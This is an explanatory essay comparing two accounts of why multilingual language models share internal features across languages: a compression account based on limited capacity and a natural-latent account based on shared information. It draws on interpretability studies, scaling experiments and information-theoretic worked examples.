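# Why language models share features across languages: testing the compression account against the natural-latent account

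## Shared features and the two explanations for them

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Many models learn from several languages at once, and the usual training objective doesn't require them to treat a French sentence and its English translation alike. Yet researchers keep finding parts of these models that respond to a concept whichever language expresses it. One explanation is that the network has limited capacity and stores the concept once to save space. Another is that the concept is a stable summary of the world, which any good predictor of text will learn to represent.

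In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small". They gave it the sentence in English, French and Chinese, and each time it answered with a word for "large" in the right language. They found components that respond to smallness, components that respond to the request for an opposite, and components that track the language of the prompt. Only the language-tracking components differed systematically between the prompts. Of the 27 components in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages.

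The researchers then swapped components between prompts. When they replaced the "opposite" components with ones taken from an English request for a synonym, the model produced a synonym in the language of the prompt, whether English, French or Chinese. Replacing the components for smallness with those for heat made it produce the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. The synonym swap needed activation well above the normal level. The researchers used six times the normal level, but the swap began to work at about four times in every language, as one would expect if the same mechanism serves all of them.

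The overlap is only partial, though. The 27 components come from groups already picked out as multilingual, so 20 out of 27 can't be used to estimate how much the model shares in general. Only 10 of them affected the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three prompts. English was also privileged, as the multilingual "say large" components often pushed harder towards English words than towards French or Chinese ones. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

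*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the experiment on another model, with slightly different results. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The paper reports hundreds of units that strongly encode the language and tens that encode the concept, but no single unit that represents "opposite" everywhere.

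### Features, neurons and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "plural" or "earthquake". The word is hard to define precisely, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing firmly to any.

At each layer, the network turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each position in the list is a neuron, so each neuron is one coordinate axis of the space of activation vectors. The network encodes each feature as a direction in this space, usually spread over many neurons. The activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

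Take a toy layer with two neurons. Let "small" have the direction (0.6, 0.8), and let the direction (0.8, −0.6) carry the language, with positive strength for French and negative strength for English. If "petit" has smallness 5 and language 2, its activation vector is

5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3, 4) + (1.6, −1.2) = (4.6, 2.8).

For the English word, the language strength is −2 and the vector is (1.4, 5.2). The first neuron's value is 4.6 in French and 1.4 in English, and we can't tell how much smallness there is from either number alone. We can recover it by multiplying the vector by the "small" direction coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 5 for French and 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 5.2 = 5 for English. The feature is the same in both languages even though the neurons' values differ.

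The two directions in this example are at right angles, so a feature along one doesn't change the reading along the other. Two neurons allow only two such directions. If the network adds a third feature along (1, 0), reading that feature off the French vector gives 4.6, even though the feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It is much less severe in a space with thousands of dimensions, because many directions there are nearly at right angles. If most features are absent most of the time, they rarely interfere with each other, and the network can filter out much of the remaining noise.

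Storing more features than there are neurons in this way is called superposition. The evidence in *Toy Models of Superposition* comes from very small networks and synthetic data. When many features were active at once, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones in directions that weren't perpendicular to each other. Superposition implies that some neurons respond to several features, but neurons can also do this without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction in its title. In the toy layer above, both neurons respond to both features even though there are as many neurons as features.

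So how does anyone find the directions in a real model? The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder takes the activation vector x and computes a strength f for every entry in the dictionary, setting negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

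where each d is a direction from the dictionary and b is a constant. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total strength of the entries in use, which pushes most of the f's to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. On average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or word fragment), and many responded to the same concept across languages. The components in the "small" example come from a close relative of this tool, a cross-layer transcoder, which learns a sparse substitute for some of the model's own layers.

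These dictionaries are approximations. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Some concepts may also not fit a direction, and *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) looks for curved surfaces instead. Its attempt to sort the concepts that translations share left much of the overlap unlabelled. It lists shared punctuation and sentence structure as possible sources of the grammatical part, so some of what looks like shared meaning could be shared punctuation.

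### Three findings that all get called sharing

Claims that a model "shares" a concept between languages rest on at least three kinds of measurement, and they don't imply one another.

One is neuron overlap, meaning that the same neurons are active for the same concept across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) scored how well each neuron's activity identifies sentences containing each of 200 concepts, separately for each language. They then checked whether the scores agreed between languages. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters, agreement was weak early in training and had grown substantially by step 400,000. But neuron overlap is a loose standard, because unrelated features can use the same neurons. In the toy layer, "small" and the language direction use exactly the same two neurons.

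Shared features are stricter evidence. A shared feature is one direction inside one model that represents the same concept in two or more languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, trained sparse autoencoders on two models of 8 billion parameters and found directions that represent number, gender and tense in many languages. When they removed only the multilingual features, the ability to predict these grammatical properties fell to near chance in every language they tested. The published version of the paper, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), explains that directions are preferable to neurons because changing a neuron often disturbs unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to show that a shared neuron is responsible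 for how the model handles a concept.

Two sets of representations are alignable if they match after a simple map such as a rotation. If the toy layer is turned by ninety degrees, "small" moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). Comparing the raw numbers would show no similarity, because the two directions are at right angles, but a quarter turn makes them coincide. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found a similar match between models that had each learned a single language. When they rotated an internal state from an English model and inserted it into a German one, the German model in most cases switched to the English model's answer on a factual question. Separate models don't share a direction in Brinkmann and colleagues' sense, because they share no parameters. A single model might also hold English and French copies of a concept in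 different places, related by a rotation, and these wouldn't count as a shared feature either.

A shared feature makes alignment trivial, because the map leaves the feature's direction unchanged. But alignment doesn't imply a shared feature, and high similarity scores are even weaker evidence of one. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* describes a training method that raised two standard measures of similarity between languages at nearly every layer. When the researchers swapped the supposedly shared values from one language into another, the values were not consistently more interchangeable where similarity was higher.

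The analysis below depends on distinguishing neuron overlap, shared features and alignable representations, because the two explanations don't apply equally to all three. Most of the evidence comes from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the findings may not hold for much larger models.

### The two explanations

According to the compression account, models share features because they have a fixed number of parameters. Three separate copies of smallness, one for each language, use parameters that could help predict something else. If parameters are scarce, training will favour a single copy, with language-specific stages that convert into and out of it. Riemenschneider and Frank argue that limited capacity forces a model to find efficient shared representations, and they read the growing agreement between languages during training as a sign of this. Models do show signs of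 limited capacity. At a fixed size, performance in each language eventually falls as the number of training languages grows, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe the idea that each language simply gets "less space" as folk wisdom, and dispute that the limit is inherent.

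The natural-latent account explains shared features by the information that texts in different languages have in common. A Spanish report of an earthquake and a Hindi report of the same earthquake may share hardly a word, but both carry information about where it struck and how strong it was. A system that predicts either report well has to pick up that information, however much capacity it has. The name comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025). *Natural Latents* examines when two minds that make the same predictions must also have matching concepts. Its standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be estimated from any sizeable chunk of the gas and accounts for everything the chunks have in common. These are roughly the two conditions that define a natural latent. The paper is about idealised reasoners in general, so applying the idea to multilingual networks takes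 a further step. A network could also represent the earthquake's strength twice, once for Spanish and once for Hindi, and predict just as well. Even if every good predictor represents the strength, concluding that a particular model represents it once, along one direction, requires an extra premise about how networks learn.

The 20 components out of 27 fit both explanations. On the compression account, the model shares them to save space, while on the natural-latent account it has picked up smallness and oppositeness because texts in all three languages carry them. Both accounts predict shared features, so finding them doesn't favour either one. Published interpretations differ in the same way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents the "small" example as evidence of "conceptual universality", while Riemenschneider and Frank take concept neurons that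 work across languages as support for compression.

The two accounts are also partly compatible. Compression can merge features across languages only if texts in those languages have some structure in common. The accounts differ on whether sharing requires limited capacity, or whether a model with ample room to keep its languages separate would share features anyway.

### When a result can tell them apart

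A result helps decide between two explanations only to the extent that it is more probable under one than under the other. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a multilingual model has a 0.9 chance of containing some shared features if the natural-latent account is true, and a 0.8 chance if the compression account is true. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so finding shared features should move a reader who began at even odds only to about 53% for the natural-latent account. Now suppose someone builds a model with plenty of room for separate copies and finds that it shares features anyway. If the chance of this result is 0.9 under the natural-latent account and 0.2 under the compression account, the ratio is 4.5, and the same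 reader should move from even odds to about 82%.

It would take 13 weak results, each with a ratio of 1.125, to match one strong result with a ratio of 4.5. The weak results would also have to be independent, and studies that use similar tools on similar models are not. Another report of shared internal mechanisms can therefore be sound and still do little to decide between the two explanations. For example, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds that models process equivalent queries in different languages with consistent internal circuits.

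The ratio also applies when a prediction fails. If the roomy model kept its languages apart, that result would have a probability of 0.1 under the natural-latent account and 0.8 under the compression account, so it would multiply the odds in favour of compression by eight. Either account can therefore lose support from the test. But the probabilities have to come from the accounts before anyone sees the result. An advocate who can explain sharing and separation in a roomy model equally well has given both outcomes the same probability, so neither can support the advocate's account.

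Real experiments rarely come with known probabilities for their results under each explanation, and much of the argument is over what those probabilities should be. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. This result counts as a roomy-model test, and favors the natural-latent account, only if the larger model was under less pressure for space. It may not have been, because a larger model may also have had more to learn.

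## The compression account: how limited room would produce shared features

Capacity pressure is the degree to which a model has more to learn than its parameters can store separately. The compression account tries to explain shared features as a result of this pressure.

Training a model on text in several languages adjusts its parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over all the training text. If the model has a separate feature for "small" in each language, each copy needs some parameters to detect the concept in that language's words and others to use it, for example to produce an opposite. Training should favour a single shared copy if using the extra copies' parameters for something else, such as storing a rare word, would lower the loss more.

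An inequality makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be one language's share of the training tokens. Let g be the amount by which a separate copy of a concept would lower the loss on each token of that language, compared with using a shared copy. And let m be the amount by which the same parameters would lower the overall loss if they did something else. A separate copy pays for itself only if

p × g > m.

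Suppose a language supplies 10% of the tokens, and giving it its own copy of a concept would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.002 per token. The copy would then lower the average loss over all tokens by 0.0002. If using the same parameters for something else would lower the average loss by 0.0005, a shared copy is better. In a larger model, the other use might lower it by only 0.00005, and a separate copy would be better.

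For most real concepts g is probably a little above zero, because translations such as "small" and "petit" aren't used in quite the same way. If two languages used a concept identically, g would be zero and any positive m would favour merging. But if m were also zero because the model had ample room, the loss would be the same whether the features were merged or separate, and the result would depend on where training started and what the model happened to learn first.

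The least secure step in the argument is the inference that training merges the copies because merging would lower the loss. Gradient descent, which trains these models, makes many small changes to the parameters, each meant to lower the loss slightly. Two complete copies might never merge, because the first small changes towards merging them could make the predictions worse. Shared features more plausibly arise through reuse. If a model has already learned a concept in English, connecting French words to the existing feature may take fewer changes than building a new one.

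### How much room does sharing save?

Bafna and colleagues work out the compression account for one kind of room, the number of dimensions in the vector space. They require the space to meet three conditions. Within each language, concepts must have the same pattern of similarities as in a good reference space. A word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept. And no two vectors may be so close that the model can't tell them apart.

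If the reference space has D dimensions, a space for L languages needs only D + O(log L) dimensions, where the added term grows no faster than in proportion to the logarithm of L. Separate copies at right angles to one another would need L × D. If D is 1,000 and there are 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world, separate copies take up 7 million dimensions. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions can be enough for 7,000 languages, for a total of 1,030.

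They prove this by constructing such a space. Every concept has a vector in the original D dimensions, and every language has an offset, a short vector in the extra dimensions. To get the vector for "dog" in German, write the dog vector and the German offset one after the other and rescale the result to length 1. Measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. If concept vectors and offsets all have length 1 to begin with, then

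similarity of two words = ½ × (similarity of their concepts + similarity of their languages).

Suppose the concepts "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.8 and the English and German offsets have a similarity of 0.95. Then "dog" and "Hund" score ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975, "dog" and "cat" score ½ × (0.8 + 1) = 0.9, and "dog" and "Katze" score ½ × (0.8 + 0.95) = 0.875. Of the three, the translation is closest to "dog". Within a single language the offset similarity is always 1, so the ranking of similarities between concepts doesn't change. The construction works as long as any two offsets are more similar to each other than any two concepts are, but still distinguishable.

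If every pair of offsets must have a similarity between, say, 0.9 and 0.99, the number of offsets that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of L. For the 7,000 languages, all the offsets in the proof have the same large first coordinate, which keeps them similar, and the other 29 coordinates are picked at random. A given pair breaks one of the limits with a probability of about 3.3 in 100 million. With about 24.5 million pairs, the probability that at least one fails is no more than 0.82. Because this is less than 1, some arrangement must keep every pair within the limits. No arrangement can do better than logarithmic growth, because the L versions of a single concept have to stay a minimum angle apart.

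The comparison with L × D overstates how much room sharing saves, because separate copies don't need to be at right angles. A model can pack them in superposition, which Bafna and colleagues don't consider, but the same kind of counting covers that case. A space with about 400 × ln(n) dimensions has room for n directions with every pairwise similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. That comes to about 4,600 dimensions for 100,000 concepts, about 5,050 for three separate copies of every concept, and about 8,150 for 7,000 copies. So 7,000 times as many features need less than twice the room. The extra copies also wouldn't cause much interference, since most texts are in one language and the copies for the others would be inactive.

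The packed copies would break the condition that translations lie close together, but a model trained only to predict the next token doesn't have to meet that condition. The theorem assumes that the languages are aligned and derives the resulting trade-off, so it doesn't show whether training would align them.

A shortage of parameters is also more likely to matter than a shortage of dimensions. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained a model on 100 languages with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and vectors of 768 dimensions. The table that assigns a vector to each token therefore holds 250,000 × 768 = 192 million of the model's 270 million parameters. An ideal arrangement of concepts wouldn't shrink that table, because every token would still need a vector. Operations on concepts take parameters too. Three copies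 of "small" fit easily into a few thousand dimensions, but turning each copy into "large" takes additional parameters.

The theorem also assumes that all languages share one set of concepts. Bafna and colleagues note that concepts specific to one language would take up additional room.

Real models don't seem to use the compact arrangement, at least when they are small. Bafna and colleagues trained four-layer models on up to 100 languages and measured how well the vectors met the conditions. Their eight set-ups differed in whether the total amount of data was fixed, whether the languages had equal shares of it, and whether the scores covered all the languages or only the first ten. In four set-ups, every measure got worse as languages were added. In most of the other four, the scored languages kept plenty of training tokens. When a fixed total of 500 million tokens is split equally, 100 languages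 get only 5 million each, so some of the decline may come from a shortage of data.

In the one set-up suitable for the test, information about language took up as much as half of the available dimensions. In every set-up, it also overlapped heavily with information about concepts, whereas the two don't overlap at all in the construction.

### Is capacity actually scarce?

The main evidence is what Conneau and colleagues named the curse of multilinguality. They trained models with the same capacity, meaning the number of parameters, on between 7 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved performance, especially for languages with little data, but adding more lowered it. Average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

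Widening the network let a model trained on 30 languages match the one trained on 7, but a model trained on 100 languages still fell short. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 tokens throughout. They also found that enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised accuracy by 2.8%, even when they shrank the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters the same. Part of the curse therefore came from how the parameters were divided between the vocabulary and the rest of the network.

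In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) measured the effect across 252 languages with more than 10,000 small models, the largest of about 45 million parameters. They trained each multilingual model on one target language and ten others, and kept the target's vocabulary fixed so that tokenization couldn't explain the differences. For a language with a million tokens, adding similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the target language. For a language with a billion tokens, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt as much as removing 63% of the target's text, and 88% in the smallest models. They infer from the difference between model sizes that capacity is the likely cause, but they don't measure capacity use directly.

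Two more recent studies find a similar penalty in specialised tasks, though in both the cause is hard to isolate. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a 1.49-million-parameter model to rewrite informal spellings such as "tmrw" in standard form. Each of the 390 training runs used between one and twelve datasets, and each dataset covered one language or a mixture of two. A score of 1 means perfect correction, and 0 means no better than leaving the text alone. The average score over ten of the datasets peaked at 0.316 when the model was trained on two datasets and fell to 0.191 with twelve. Scores for Spanish and Italian were always below zero but improved when other datasets were added, probably because these two datasets contain so few words that need correcting.

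When Rahbar held the total amount of data fixed, the drop was 52% instead of 40%, and he concludes that data volume doesn't explain it. But he says the design can't separate a lack of parameters from interference between languages or from less training on each one. The effect of less training could be large, because training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, enough for up to 58 passes over the English dataset alone but only about seven over all twelve together.

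*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) compared 20 monolingual models with 4 multilingual ones, mostly older designs. It tested how well the models' vectors matched human judgments about ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The multilingual models did worse in both English and Spanish, even after allowing for model size. They also split words into more tokens, spread their vectors less evenly over the available directions, and in Spanish paid less attention to the word that settles the meaning. Together these three factors statistically accounted for the whole gap in performance.

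The uneven spread of the vectors is the factor closest to a shortage of room for concepts, but on its own it explained hardly any more than whether a model was multilingual. Tokenization and attention explained much more. The attention result is odd, because more attention to the helpful word went with worse performance. Trott and Rivière point out that all of these results are correlational.

Pixel models offer a cleaner test because they read text as images and have no vocabulary that could run short. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) kept the data and computation for each language fixed while adding more languages. Performance on the original languages still fell on all five benchmarks. A larger multilingual model recovered the losses and beat the smaller ones on every benchmark, although a larger model would be expected to do better anyway.

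How strong is the effect in models of a more realistic size? Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For the curse, they varied the number of languages from 4 to 50 and fitted the loss on each language to

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language, and the other symbols are constants that they estimated from the data. The middle term is the cost of limited capacity, and φ says how fast it grows with the number of languages. The last term is the cost of limited data. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that extra languages use up capacity, and the negative ψ means that each language needs less data of its own when it has company. On the cheapest path, supporting four times as many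 languages without any loss in performance takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, or 32% fewer tokens per language.

If a model kept separate parameters for each language, four times the languages would need four times the parameters. It would need no extra parameters if the languages could share all of them without any loss in performance. The measured factor of 1.4 is much closer to this second extreme, so most of the parameters seem to be useful to several languages at once. But we can't tell from this figure what those parameters do. They might handle punctuation, or copy names from earlier in the text, while concepts such as smallness remain separate for each language.

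Some studies at this scale find little or no curse of multilinguality. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, for example, trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages.

The 2025 paper reports no significant curse and finds that mixing English with other languages needn't hurt as long as each language has enough tokens. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) compared models trained on one to four languages, each with 515 billion tokens, and found no significant drop in performance in English, French or German. Its corpus was unusually favourable because the French, German and Spanish texts were translations of the English ones. These findings are compatible with the mild penalty Longpre and colleagues estimate. Capacity pressure looks severe in models with a few million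 parameters but modest in models with a few billion.

If merging frees room, similar languages should interfere with each other least, but the results conflict. In two-language models with 2 billion parameters, Longpre and colleagues found less interference between languages with the same script. The average score was −0.23 for these pairs and −0.39 for the rest, where zero means the second language neither helps nor hinders. But Chang and colleagues found that similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones when the target language had plenty of data, and in the pixel models, adding new languages in a familiar script did as much harm as adding new scripts. Perhaps similar languages share more and also interfere with each other more.

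These studies all focus on performance, which is a poor guide to how much a model shares features across languages. A large drop in performance from adding languages could mean that the model has merged all the features it can and is still short of room, or that it failed to merge them. A model with no such drop may share features efficiently, or it may have room for a separate copy of each feature for every language. Trott and Rivière also looked inside their models, but they didn't test whether English and Spanish use the same features.

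### Three versions of the account

Writers who explain sharing by compression can mean at least three different things, and only one of them strictly requires a shortage of room.

In the scarcity version, the model doesn't have room for separate copies. In the inequality, m is high because every parameter is needed for something else, and it falls towards zero as the model grows. In the simplicity version, training tends to produce simpler solutions even when there is room for complicated ones. This could happen through weight decay, which penalizes large parameter values and so in effect adds an amount to m that remains however large the model is.

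The pooling version concerns g. If two languages share a feature, the model can learn it from text in both. Suppose a concept occurs 1,000 times in the Swahili training text and a million times in the English, and the error in learning it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the concept works the same way in both languages, a shared feature would have an error about 32 times smaller than a Swahili-only copy. For Swahili, g is then negative, and a separate copy would be worse than sharing even if it took up no room. For English, sharing reduces the error by only about 0.05%.

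| | Scarcity | Simplicity | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same data | Less sharing | Little change | Little change, or more sharing |
| More data per language, same model | More sharing | Little change | Less sharing |
| A language with a small share of the data | Merges into the larger languages | Merges about as much as others | Merges if its own data are scarce |
| Concepts most likely to merge | Those where a separate copy gains least | Those that work alike across languages | Those rare in at least one language |
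| Geometry | Shared directions, compact language information | Shared directions | Shared directions |

The scarcity and pooling versions differ most clearly in what they predict about data. If limited room causes sharing, giving every language more text should increase it, because a model of fixed size then has more to learn. If pooling causes sharing, more text should reduce it, because each language then has enough text of its own. The scarcity version also depends on a language's proportion of the corpus, while the pooling version depends on its amount of text. A language that makes up 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus still has 100 billion tokens. The scarcity version predicts that it will rarely get separate copies, because its small share makes p small, but on the pooling version it has little left to gain from English.

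The experiments relevant to model size use deliberately oversized models. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, languages with little data gained the equivalent of 33% more text in the largest models and only 12% in the smallest. This suggests that pooling, or learning from other languages, takes some room of its own, so its benefits needn't fade as models grow. The machine-translated corpus also suits the pooling version of the account, because its text in every language had the same content as the English.

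Scarcity and pooling both favour merging rare concepts. A separate copy of a rare concept lowers the loss on too few tokens to justify the space when space is scarce, and it has few examples to learn from unless languages pool their data. Common concepts in languages with plenty of data are the better test, because pooling helps them little and a small difference in usage could justify a separate copy if the model has space. The simplicity version still predicts merging when the usage is close enough. Cloned languages, which give every token of a real language a new identity, are the extreme case because the clone's usage is identical to the original's.

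The versions differ less in the geometry they predict. All of them predict shared features in the strict sense, with languages using the same direction for a concept. A Spanish copy of "small" that is only a rotation of the English one needs its own parameters, and training on English text wouldn't improve it. Only the scarcity version implies pressure to keep information about language compact, and the small models that Bafna and colleagues trained did not do so. It also implies pressure for unrelated features to occupy the same neurons, so the kind of neuron overlap that Riemenschneider and Frank measured could rise without any concepts merging.

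The earlier example gave sharing in a roomy model a probability of 0.2 under the compression account, which is reasonable only for the scarcity version. Under the simplicity version, the probability might be 0.8 or 0.9, about the same as under the natural-latent account, so finding sharing would hardly favour either one. Sharing in a roomy model can therefore be strong evidence against the scarcity version and almost no evidence against the other two.

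## The natural-latent account: what the theorem guarantees

The natural-latent account relies on Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about two agents who make the same predictions. The proof puts no limit on either agent's memory or parameters, so the theorem doesn't depend on a model being short of capacity. To predict shared features, however, the account needs further assumptions, because the theorem is about information and a shared feature is one particular way of storing it. Most of what the account predicts about language models comes from these assumptions.

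### Mediation and redundancy

Call the agents Alice and Bob, and suppose both observe X₁ and X₂, say an English news report and a Spanish one. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as whether an earthquake happened. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ:

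P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about the Spanish report by reading the English one. Redundancy requires that either report on its own be enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0.

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after reading X₁. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Mediation requires Λ to include everything the reports have in common, and redundancy rules out anything that appears in only one of them.

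Now suppose Bob gives every combination of reports the same probability as Alice does, and his own latent Λ_B also satisfies mediation. It needn't satisfy redundancy, so it may contain irrelevant detail. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ is then a function of Λ_B. Anyone who knew that function and the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of Alice's without seeing either report.

The reason is that two independent variables can't always be equal unless they are constant. Suppose that, for some value of Bob's latent, the chance of an earthquake were still 70%. Given that value, the reports are independent and each would indicate an earthquake 70% of the time, so they would contradict each other in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. But redundancy means that both reports are always correct, so they never contradict each other. The chance must therefore be 0% or 100% for every value of Bob's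 latent, which means that the latent determines whether there was an earthquake.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee to hold whichever latent Bob uses. Bob could use the English report itself, because the two reports are independent once the English one is known. So Λ must be computable from the English report alone and, by the same reasoning, from the Spanish report alone. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent can be computed from the other, so the two carry the same information.

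A natural latent doesn't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The flips are independent given the bias, but one flip isn't enough to work out the bias, and no other variable does better. With two batches of 500 flips, either batch gives a decent estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. For language, this suggests looking at long documents or collections of documents, since a single sentence may reveal too little.

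### Two reports of one earthquake

Suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of happening. An English report reveals the outcome and names one of eight English-speaking witnesses, chosen at random, which adds 3 bits specific to that report. A Spanish report does the same with eight witnesses of its own. Each report carries 4 bits, but together they carry only 7, because both include the same bit about the earthquake. The shared information is therefore 4 + 4 − 7 = 1 bit.

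The earthquake is an exact natural latent here. Given whether it happened, the choice of English witness is independent of the choice of Spanish witness. We can also tell from either report alone whether it happened. Any latent that explains the overlap between the reports must determine whether the earthquake happened.

Now let each report be wrong about the earthquake 5% of the time, independently of the other. A reader of the English report is only 95% sure, so the redundancy error is

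H(Λ | X₁) = −0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 ≈ 0.29 bits,

and it is the same for the Spanish report. The approximate version of the theorem limits the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's:

H(Λ | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red.

ε_med is the overlap between the reports that Bob's latent leaves unexplained, and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's latent. If Bob's latent explains all of the overlap, the limit is 0 + 2 × 0.286 ≈ 0.57 bits, so his latent must contain at least 0.43 of the 1 bit of information about the earthquake. At an error rate of about 11%, the limit reaches a full bit, and the theorem no longer guarantees that his latent contains any information about the earthquake.

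Using three reports in each language, all with independent errors, greatly reduces the redundancy error, to about 0.04 bits, and the limit, to 0.09 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way because their bound is much tighter for two large batches than for many small ones.

The errors rule out an exact natural latent, however small they are. *Two Classical Answers to “What do Two Variables Share?”* (2026) explains why with two older measures of common information. The first is the information both observers can extract with certainty, and the second is the information needed to explain all their agreement. A natural latent is exact only if both measures equal the information the observations share. For two yes-or-no observations that disagree 10% of the time, the observers can extract 0 bits with certainty, the observations share 0.531 bits, and explaining all the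 agreement takes 0.873 bits.

The two earthquake reports disagree 9.5% of the time and share 0.547 bits of information. The earthquake explains all of their agreement, but it carries 0.880 bits about the two reports together. Because this is more than they share, each report can still add to the other's information about the earthquake. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives the total added: the information the latent carries about both reports, minus the information they share, plus any agreement the latent leaves unexplained. With the earthquake as the latent, this gives 0.880 − 0.547 + 0 = 0.333 bits, or about 0.17 bits for each report.

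The rule has an odd consequence for quantities such as the strength of an earthquake. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* considers a die with an unknown bias. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, Alice would gain roughly half a bit more information about the bias by seeing Bob's run too, however long the runs are. His rolls double her sample, which halves the variance of her estimate, and halving a variance always adds half a bit.

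Coarse facts can be inferred more reliably than exact ones. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Someone who sees only the second batch can tell whether most flips in the first were heads, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. So languages should agree more closely on whether an earthquake was strong than on exactly how strong it was.

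### From two agents to one network

To apply the theorem to a language model, let Alice be an ideal reader who uses the earthquake to explain the reports, and let Bob be the model. They have to agree on how likely each English report is to occur together with each Spanish one. Training does little to make a model's estimates of these probabilities accurate, because most English and Swahili texts, for example, aren't translations of one another or accounts of the same events, and a model seldom has to predict a Swahili report from an English one. Two models that have each seen only one language, different from the other's, have no observations in common.

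We can avoid this problem by taking X₁ and X₂ to be two halves of the same document. Each half of a long Swahili report probably reveals whether there was an earthquake, so the theorem can apply within Swahili and, separately, within English. But this gives us one latent for Swahili and another for English, with no proof that they are the same variable.

Wentworth and Lorell discuss a similar problem with the word "dog". Two people can agree on what dogs are without having seen the same dog, because any large and varied sample of dogs reveals roughly the same general properties. The equivalent assumption for text is that both languages' texts are large samples of reports about the same kinds of things. This common-world assumption is reasonable for earthquakes but weaker for legal terms, or when one language's corpus is mostly news and the other's is mostly scripture.

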